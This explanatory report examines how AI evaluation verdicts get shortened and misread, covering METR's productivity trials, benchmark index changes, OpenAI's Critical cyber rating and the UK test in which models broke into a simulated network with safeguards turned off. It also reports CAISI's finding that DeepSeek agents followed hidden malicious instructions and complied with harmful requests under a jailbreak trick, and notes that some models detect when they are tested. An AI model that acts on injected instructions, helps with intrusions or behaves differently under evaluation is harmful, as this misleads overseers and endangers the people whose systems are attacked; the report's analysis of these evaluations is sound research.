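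The choice of papers biases the result in the other direction. The audit searched for terms such as "GPT" and "large language model", so it missed papers that mentioned the model only in the methods section. From a sample of the papers it had left out, the audit estimated that its search had caught about 60% of eligible papers in two large topic areas. The missed papers seemed to be somewhat further behind the frontier than the included ones, though the evidence was weak.

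The audit made the same compromise as many of the papers it examined. The researchers had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. They call it a frontier model, even though DeepSeek also has a larger one, V4 Pro. But they published the model's name, its settings and their prompt, so anyone can repeat the work with a better model. They couldn't afford to have people code all 18,574 papers, so they compared the model's answers on 150 papers with those of models from other companies. Different models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with careful human readers.

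Both medians measure the gap on the day of the test. Someone who reads the paper two years later compares the models it tested with much newer ones, so the gap that matters to them is larger than either figure.

### Is an outdated result wrong?

*Frontier Lag* cautions that how far a study's model was behind the frontier doesn't measure how wrong its conclusions are. The audit didn't rerun any of the studies, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions would change with a newer model. It also tested for an asymmetry between positive and negative findings but couldn't confirm one.

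A newer model isn't always better at a given task. GPT-6.2 Sol, which replaced GPT-6.1 Sol in November 2026, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often, according to Artificial Analysis. So a reader who dismisses an old finding because it was about last year's model may be making the same kind of mistake as one who applies the finding to every model.

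There are also good reasons to test an older or cheaper model. A hospital whose staff use GPT-4o mini needs a study of GPT-4o mini, and researchers who want others to repeat their work may prefer an open-weight model that no company can withdraw. Researchers also often had no choice. The medical journal *NEJM AI* published its first issue in January 2024, with papers submitted in early 2023, before any model had a reasoning setting to report. The lag does little harm when a paper names the model and date and limits its conclusion to them.

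### METR's trial of experienced developers

A well-known example of a result cited without its date comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon chart. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers work faster. The programmers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A typical task took about two hours.

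For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading tools from February to June 2025, when the trial took place, but only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The team measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

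Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so it was fairly clear that AI slowed them down, but not by how much. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

A developer who takes 19% longer to do the same work is not "19% slower". Their speed falls by 16%, because they get through 1/1.19, or 84%, as much per hour.

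Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't show that AI was unhelpful in other settings, or that future models wouldn't speed up the same developers on the same projects. The paper's title includes "Early-2025 AI". In a later post, METR (2025) wrote that it had expected people to share the main chart without reading the paper. It considered a chart title about developers overestimating their speedup, which seemed likely to stay true for longer, but decided that this would underplay the slowdown it had measured. So it kept the slowdown and fit as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle.

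### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR considers the new data unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
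|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI having no effect. The bigger problem is that developers had become attached to their AI tools. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on one task and 90% on another. If the developer submits only the first, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. Some developers also found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else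 while an AI agent ran.

METR (2026) concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its estimates of the speedup were probably too low. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The second experiment gave good reason to stop using the 19% figure to describe current AI, but did not provide an equally reliable replacement.

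### Two wrong versions of the same update

Some writers misreported the follow-up in opposite directions. In April 2026, a blog post by Moon (2026) said that METR's update had left the finding unchanged and that developers using AI were still 19% slower. The same month, Bowley (2026) warned in *METR’s developer productivity research* about posts claiming that the new research showed an 18% productivity boost. Those posts had the right number but left out its wide interval, the ten people it came from and METR's own judgment that the data was unreliable.

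Others missed the update altogether. In July, five months after METR published it, a user of the Chinese news site Sina posted *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "AI-written code lowers developer efficiency by 19%". The post gave the number of developers and tasks, named the tools and noted that future ones might do better. But it didn't mention that the trial was from early 2025, so a reader could reasonably take it as news about the tools of July 2026.

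In October, Vonk (2026) complained in *What AI code costs you after it is written* that the 19% slowdown figure was still circulating without the February results. Vonk thinks the trial is still good evidence that developers can't judge their own speed. That finding will probably hold up longer than the slowdown figure, but it also comes from a particular time, and developers have had much more practice with AI since then.

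A careful title and a published correction weren't enough to prevent these mistakes. The examples are mostly personal blogs, and they don't show how common the mistakes are.

Newer evidence mostly suggests that AI raises productivity. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI had tripled their speed, while estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR was wary of these answers, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 companies instead of self-reports, and found that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity. The companies' output rose by less, and with agents this was because colleagues needed more time to review the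 code. Evidence that AI makes developers faster therefore still doesn't show how much more productive it makes software companies.

### The measuring scale has a date too

Even a score with a model name and a date can mislead if the test has changed. On September 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* gave the model 61 on the company's Intelligence Index. On November 17, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Sol 57 and described it as "on par with GPT-6 Astra". A reader comparing the two articles might conclude that GPT-6 Astra had lost four points since September.

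A new version of the index almost certainly explains the difference. The September score comes from version 4.1.1 and the November one from version 5. Artificial Analysis lists three intermediate versions in September alone, and none of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 appears unchanged in version 5.

The same models' scores moved sharply within September, when the company replaced several tests.

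| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The scores dropped by different amounts, so subtracting a fixed number from an old score doesn't convert it to the new scale. GPT-6 Astra went from five points behind Fable 5.1 to level with it, and from level with GPT-5.6 Sol to six points ahead. It also overtook Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had been ahead on September 3.

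The new tests were harder, and Astra was relatively good at them. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, on which leading models were scoring above 90%, and added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. Astra had the top score on GDP.pdf, with just 33.2%. Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 59.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.9%. Terminal-Bench has a 10% weight, so that 19.2-point gap accounts for about 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol.

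Artificial Analysis had reasons for the changes. A test can't separate the leading models when they all score above 90%, and developers can train models to do well on public questions. When it announced version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that the frontier was now moving too fast to wait. It also doubled the share of the index based on private tests or answers, to 40%. The timing was awkward, a day after the first Astra article, but Fable 5.1 still led on version 4.2 and the company had been working on its next index for months.

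On September 3, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an Artificial Analysis article that put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1. By September 9, Artificial Analysis had rewritten the article, at the same web address, to put the two models level. Willison's post still gives the original verdict. Both verdicts are correct for their version of the index, but a reader who follows his link to check the quotation could easily think he had made a mistake.

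Over a longer period, the changes can hide progress. VentureBeat reported that when the company introduced version 4.0 in January 2026, the top models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the previous version. The top score rose to 66 by September 1, then fell to 53 later that month. A chart joining those four numbers would show two sharp drops in AI performance in one year, when only the tests had become harder. Raschka avoids this in his online gallery of language models by keeping scores from different versions apart and marking a model "N/A" if it has no score on the current version.

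The hallucination rate has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59% in November. These figures come from different versions of the AA-Omniscience test, because Artificial Analysis moved to a new version in October. The newer model may well guess more often, but a reader would need both models' rates on the same version to know how much more.

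## How do shortened verdicts affect decisions about AI?

Some verdicts trigger an action. A buyer may consider only models that score at least 80 on a test, and an AI company may promise extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain risk level. Both rules turn a result that could take many values into a yes or a no.

### How often a pass mark gives the wrong answer

Suppose the pass mark is 80 and a model's true score, its average over many versions of the test, is 79. A single test has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing is

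P(pass) = Φ( (true score − pass mark) / standard error ) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The model should fail, but it passes about 31% of the time.

| True score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.6% |
| 77 | 7% |
| 79 | 31% |
| 81 | 69% |
| 83 | 93% |
| 85 | 99.4% |

Most mistakes happen close to the pass mark, where they often do little harm. A buyer who wanted a model that scored 80 and gets one that scored 79 has lost almost nothing. But the consequences can be large for developers if one wins a contract and another with a nearly identical model doesn't.

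Retries make wrong passes more common. If the developer can run three independent versions of the test and report any pass, the model with a true score of 79 passes 67% of the time.

Poor test settings can distort a verdict more than chance does. When CAISI left out a recommended prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10%. If poor settings take 5 points off a model's true score of 84, the model will fail about 69% of the time. Adding questions makes this worse because the test measures the lowered score more precisely. With four times as many questions, the model would fail 84% of the time.

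An evaluator can make one kind of mistake rarer by accepting more of the other. If the evaluator requires a score of 83.3, a model with a true score of 80 passes only 5% of the time, but an adequate model with a true score of 82 fails 74% of the time. When a high score is a sign of danger, a cautious evaluator would lower the cut-off instead. Treating every model that scores 76.7 or more as dangerous would miss a model with a true score of 80 only 5% of the time, but would also restrict some harmless ones.

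### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version has two risk levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI defines the levels in words and applies them using both test results and expert judgment, so the error rate calculation in the example above isn't possible here.

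OpenAI has acted on the rating. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. By August 11, it had paused some of that development and was tightening its restrictions on testing, according to *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026). "Cannot rule out" works like the lower cut-off in the example, since OpenAI took precautions before it was sure that Astra had these capabilities. A headline that dropped those words would have overstated the finding, but the right precautions would have been much the same.

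When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said the model had reached the critical cyber threshold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this rating assumes Astra is "given the appropriate tools and access". The new restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests, which try to trick a model into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve requests, though OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

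Some descriptions of the rating left out part of its meaning. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, described Astra as capable of "hacking well-protected systems" but omitted the condition about tools and access. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the consumer technology site Android Central called Critical a "threat level". But the rating describes what the model can do, while the threat also depends on who can use it and how well the safeguards work. Android Central described the safeguards in the next few sentences, so an attentive reader could work out the difference between the rating and the threat.

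The label also leaves out how capable the model is. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. With a pass mark of 50%, Astra would pass the first version and fail the second. A model can deserve the Critical rating even if it fails most of a hard test, because an attacker may need only one way into a system.

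### The UK test in December 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave independent support for the rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. The models had to break into it without human help.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
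|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Three conditions limit what these results show. The institute turned off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first gaining access to the network.

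The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. They show that the models can plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical. The extra access leaves a little doubt, because a complete attack would normally include gaining that access. The institute plans to test the two stages separately.

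The word "solve" also covers very different success rates. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve an easier simulated network called The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate (Wilson's method) is 11% to 60%, compared with 76% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12. This difference matters less to a criminal who can keep trying than to someone who needs a model to work every time. Ten independent attempts with a 30% chance each have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, assuming nobody notices the failed attempts.

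### What the news kept

Several headlines, including Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) and Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), gave the completion time as five hours. That figure comes from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took five hours and 18 minutes. Its median time was almost three times as long. Euronews also attributed the time to "models", although only one model achieved it.

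Constantin (2026) used the same figure in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but gave both medians further down. Constantin also stated directly under the headline that the safeguards were off, and mentioned the setup error in a later subheading. Kovacs (2026) left the time out of the headline *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, which avoided the problem of headlining the best run.

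*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, reported that the safeguards were off and that no human team defended the network. It left out the extra starting access and gave the best time without identifying it as the best. It also put "just over five hours" next to the five months the institute spent building the test. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

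None of these five headlines mentioned the safeguards, but some of the articles included the conditions. As with health news, people who read only the headline missed more. A handful of articles about one result doesn't show how often such details are left out.

Not all of the omissions exaggerated the danger. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be capable of more. Euronews put that phrase directly under its headline but did not mention there the conditions that had made the test easier.

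### Which conditions would change a decision?

A condition left out of a verdict matters if knowing it would lead someone to choose differently. The answers below are inferences from the results, since nobody has tested how real decision-makers respond to shortened verdicts.

| Decision | Condition that could change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should OpenAI let the public use the model? | Safeguards off | The test shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, but not how often they fail |
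| Should a company pay people to watch its network? | No active defenders | The test can't show how often a security team would catch the model |
| Should it spend more on keeping attackers out, or on limiting the damage once they are in? | Extra starting access | The models began with some access, so the test says little about the first step |
| Should it fix known flaws faster? | Probably none of them | Cheap automated attacks make delays riskier in every case |

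How long an attack typically takes matters only to some defenders. A company that takes a week to notice an intruder is too slow to stop either a five-hour or a fifteen-hour attack, but a company whose staff check for intruders every eight hours might stop the longer attack and not the shorter one.

The safeguards condition is the easiest to misunderstand. A small business owner who reads that Astra can break into a hardened network may think any OpenAI customer can now do so, which the test didn't show. But the condition is less reassuring to a government planning for the next few years, because criminals could find ways around the safeguards, or another developer could release an equally capable model without any.

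On the day the institute published its results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and fix flaws within hours. The NCSC had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it was well placed to know the conditions. Its advice is close to the last row of the table, where the conditions matter least.

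The result is harder to link to wider policy. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for the UK's G20 presidency. The institute published the next day, so he can't have been reacting to the headlines. He may have already known the result, since the institute is part of the government and had tested GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13.

### Regulators and benchmarks

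*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists where the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a formal role. Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, they help determine whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". A model with these capabilities counts as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Benchmarks should also help developers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15. An amendment has postponed those requirements until at least December 2027.

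For now, the Act's clearest cut-off is based on training computation, not benchmark scores. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this number fairly precisely, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and benchmark results could then matter a great deal. The legal role of benchmarks is documented, but their effect on particular classifications is mostly untested.

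Eriksson and colleagues, European Commission researchers writing in their own names, warn against placing "disproportionate trust" in benchmarks. They reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the criticisms into nine kinds, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and developers gaming the tests. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as AI models.

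The review shows that the problems are varied and well known, but not how common they are. The team started with well-cited critiques, followed their citations and kept only publications mainly about the limitations of benchmarks, so the review was designed to collect criticism. The review also doesn't trace a particular regulatory mistake to a benchmark. Regulators can ask for the full results, so they have less reason than the public to rely on a headline. The greater danger for them may be a detailed score from a test that doesn't measure what matters under the law.

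The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, similarly describes an "evaluation gap": pre-release test results don't reliably predict what happens in real use. It also notes that some models can tell when they are being tested. The report advises governments and sets no rules, but it describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. As with Astra in August, uncertainty was enough to justify action, and a verdict of just "safe" or "unsafe" would have hidden that uncertainty.

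### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek entered politics almost at once. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, it published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The evaluation used 19 benchmarks.

The announcement said that DeepSeek lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. The support for these claims varied:

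- On performance, the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- On cost, a single American model, GPT-5-mini, was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance. That doesn't mean American models are cheaper in general.
- On security, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. With a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

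Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further, saying that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so it had no results for other Chinese models, or for French or Canadian ones.

The cost comparison also went out of date quickly. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, on September 29 and cut its prices by more than half. A buyer who read the announcement the next day needed to know that it covered V3.1 at the old price.

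Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a political attack in a blog post. He argued that CAISI had found no backdoor or data theft, and that people who run DeepSeek's models on their own computers don't send their data to China. These are good objections to calling the models a foreign security threat, because poor safeguards aren't evidence of sabotage. But they don't address the finding about hidden instructions. A firm that lets an agent read its e-mail has reason to worry if outsiders can easily take control of the agent, whatever the developer intended.

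Decisions are hard to trace to CAISI's evaluation, and its clearest documented effect is on what officials said. Texas and Australia had banned DeepSeek from government devices by early February 2025, and parts of the US Commerce Department did so in March, months before CAISI published the evaluation. It could plausibly have made those bans easier to keep or deterred some private buyers, but neither effect is documented.

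### Do the errors overstate or understate AI?

Release announcements tend to overstate, because developers choose which results to feature. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. In a working paper, *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε / B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is a predictable bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. As a test gets too easy for the best models, B falls and the noise grows, which can push a score either way. Leaked questions add to ξ and push it up. The formula separates the two errors but doesn't show how large either is in practice.

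Other errors make AI look weaker than it is. Academic studies often test models well behind the frontier, and readers apply the results to newer ones. Evaluators may give a model too little time or poor instructions. Thesis9 notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different prompts.

Forecasts suggest that people have often underestimated AI progress recently. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the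 companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems on the test in June, which may explain part of that gap but can't explain the revenue.

Todd's review doesn't show that headlines caused the low forecasts. People with the full results also forecast too low. The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, and the institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government hadn't expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. Fast growth may be hard to predict, even for people who know every test condition.

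Shortened verdicts that overstate a model's abilities don't offset ones that understate them unless the same person sees both. A hospital manager who follows company announcements could buy a model that isn't ready, while a colleague who reads only medical journals could reject one that is ready. No experiment seems to have given buyers or officials the same AI evaluation in short and full versions and compared their choices, so the size of either effect is unknown. Which error is worse depends on the decision. Overestimating a model is worse when a hospital wants to use it for diagnosis, but underestimating it is worse when a security team has to defend against it.

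## Which ways of reporting keep the detail without losing the reader?

Readers may skip a margin of error or a test condition added to a headline verdict, or they may read it and stop trusting the result. Researchers have studied the loss of trust more closely, though with unemployment figures and health statistics, not AI scores.

### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one version, everyone read an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

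*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It used an estimate of the share of infected people aged 70 to 80 who needed hospital care, about 17%, with a range of 10% to 34%.

The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone.

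| What the text added | Trust in the number (van der Bles) | Trust in the number (Kerr) | Trust in the source (van der Bles) | Trust in the source (Kerr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A range | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| A statement that the number was uncertain | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

A drop of 0.55 means that about 71% of people who saw the number alone trusted it more than the typical person who read the vague statement. For a drop of 0.15, the figure is 56%. The effects of a range on trust in the source are small enough that they could be due to chance.

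People who learn that an estimate could be wrong should trust it slightly less. The vague statement probably lowers trust more because it gives no limit on how wrong the estimate could be. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range also makes the source look less incompetent, since someone must have calculated it.

The wording of the range may matter too. In an experiment on unemployment figures, "±99,000" reduced trust in the number, but writing the same range out after the estimate did not. A later experiment on migration found no clear loss of trust with either format. AI evaluators often use "±", which can mean either a standard error or a 95% interval, and writing out the range would at least avoid that confusion.

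Single hedging words did no harm but also did little good. Adding "estimated" or "around" didn't make people see the number as more uncertain.

The team also tested a real story on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", while others saw only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but there was no clear difference in how much the two groups trusted the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

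These experiments also found that halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers notice a range, but without context they may not know whether it is wide. If two models score 92% and 90% on a short test, a journalist should probably add that the gap is too small to show which model is better.

Other research mostly agrees that stating uncertainty does little damage to trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design problems. Most of the studies used invented situations, so they may not show how people react to an organization they already like or dislike.

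An average near zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of communicating uncertainty on trust depends on whether the evidence fits what readers already believe (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for attitudes to immigration, so the pattern may vary by topic.

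The kind of uncertainty reported also affects credibility. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found a small gain in credibility when the uncertainty came from gaps in knowledge (d = 0.09) and a small loss when it came from disagreement among experts (d = −0.12). The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which readers trusted scientists more when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves. An AI company may therefore lose less trust by publishing its own margin of error than by waiting for an outside tester to dispute its score.

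Admitting uncertainty early can also preserve trust when a result changes. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes an experiment about an invented vaccine. When new evidence contradicted a health authority's statement, the authority lost less trust if it had originally said the finding was uncertain. AI rankings can change within weeks, so this reason for stating uncertainty may be stronger for AI evaluators than for most statisticians.

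### Verdicts with a confidence rating

Medicine and climate science both have established ways to give a short verdict along with a rating of the evidence behind it.

Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE. They rate their certainty in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if:

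- the studies have serious flaws;
- the results are inconsistent;
- the estimate is imprecise;
- researchers seem to have left unfavorable results unpublished;
- the evidence is indirect, because the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones that matter.

Reviewers who use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, can lower their rating of how certain the evidence is, or raise it, for example if the effect is very large. A GRADE summary table usually puts the rating next to the size of the effect and the number of patients, with reasons for any downgrade. Reviewers rate the strength of a recommendation separately, because doctors also have to consider side effects, cost and what patients want.

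Reporting how indirect the evidence is would be especially useful for AI. A score on GPQA Diamond can be precise evidence of how well a model answers hard multiple-choice questions, but it is indirect evidence of how well the model would help in a laboratory. An evaluator could be highly certain of the score but have little certainty that the model is "good at science".

A certainty rating can still mislead if only some findings have one. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people trusted a claim less when its evidence was labelled low quality, but they treated a claim with no label much like one labelled high quality. A developer that honestly rated its evidence as low quality could therefore look worse than a rival that gave no rating.

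The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales to describe uncertainty. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Its likelihood scale ties everyday words to fixed ranges of probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%.

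The fixed meanings help the scientists who write the reports, but most readers don't know them. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers varied widely, depending partly on people's views about climate change, and were generally too close to 50%. People took "very likely", for example, to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought the answers closer to the official meanings. The team found a similar pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries.

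CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it was released. One reader could take "probably" to mean a 55% chance and another 95%. An evaluator who can justify a number could print it after the word. A label such as "Critical" has no probability attached, so the best substitute is a short definition in the same sentence.

### Reporting tools for AI

Several groups have proposed standard ways to report AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards*, whose audit found so many missing test settings, is also a working website. It places each score on a path with up to five levels:

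- family: a group of related benchmarks;
- composite: a collection that combines several benchmarks, if the score comes from one;
- benchmark: an individual test;
- split: a part of that test;
- metric: the scoring rule.

For example, a reader can trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" through the MATH family and the Artificial Analysis collection to the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics section, and the metric used, accuracy. The reader can then see that the score covers only one section of one of the MATH tests.

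The site has two views of the same records. In one, researchers can see exactly which settings are missing and how settings differ between two tests. The default view, for policymakers and other nonspecialists, replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also shows what the benchmark measures, its main limitation and who it is for. Evaluators don't have to fill in every field, because the software collects what it can from existing records.

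The team interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, all recruited through its own contacts. Their feedback was generally positive, and one policy specialist said the time the tool saved was "huge". But people can like a tool without drawing better conclusions from it. The team plans more systematic user tests and is working to connect the tool to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

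A separate proposal with a similar name, *EvalCards* (2025), asks developers to list which languages they tested and whether a test used images, text or both. A model sold as "multilingual" may have test scores in only a few languages.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria for what developers should report, including the number of questions, the model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and a margin of error. Developers should also compare the model with human experts and state which scores would show that it has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Everything has to be in the developer's own report, so a human comparison in the original benchmark paper doesn't count. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer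 can instead show it to an independent body that vouches for it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of STREAM's creators, applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question or full details of how the company had tried to get the best performance from its model. The reports predate STREAM, so they don't show whether the standard changes what companies publish.

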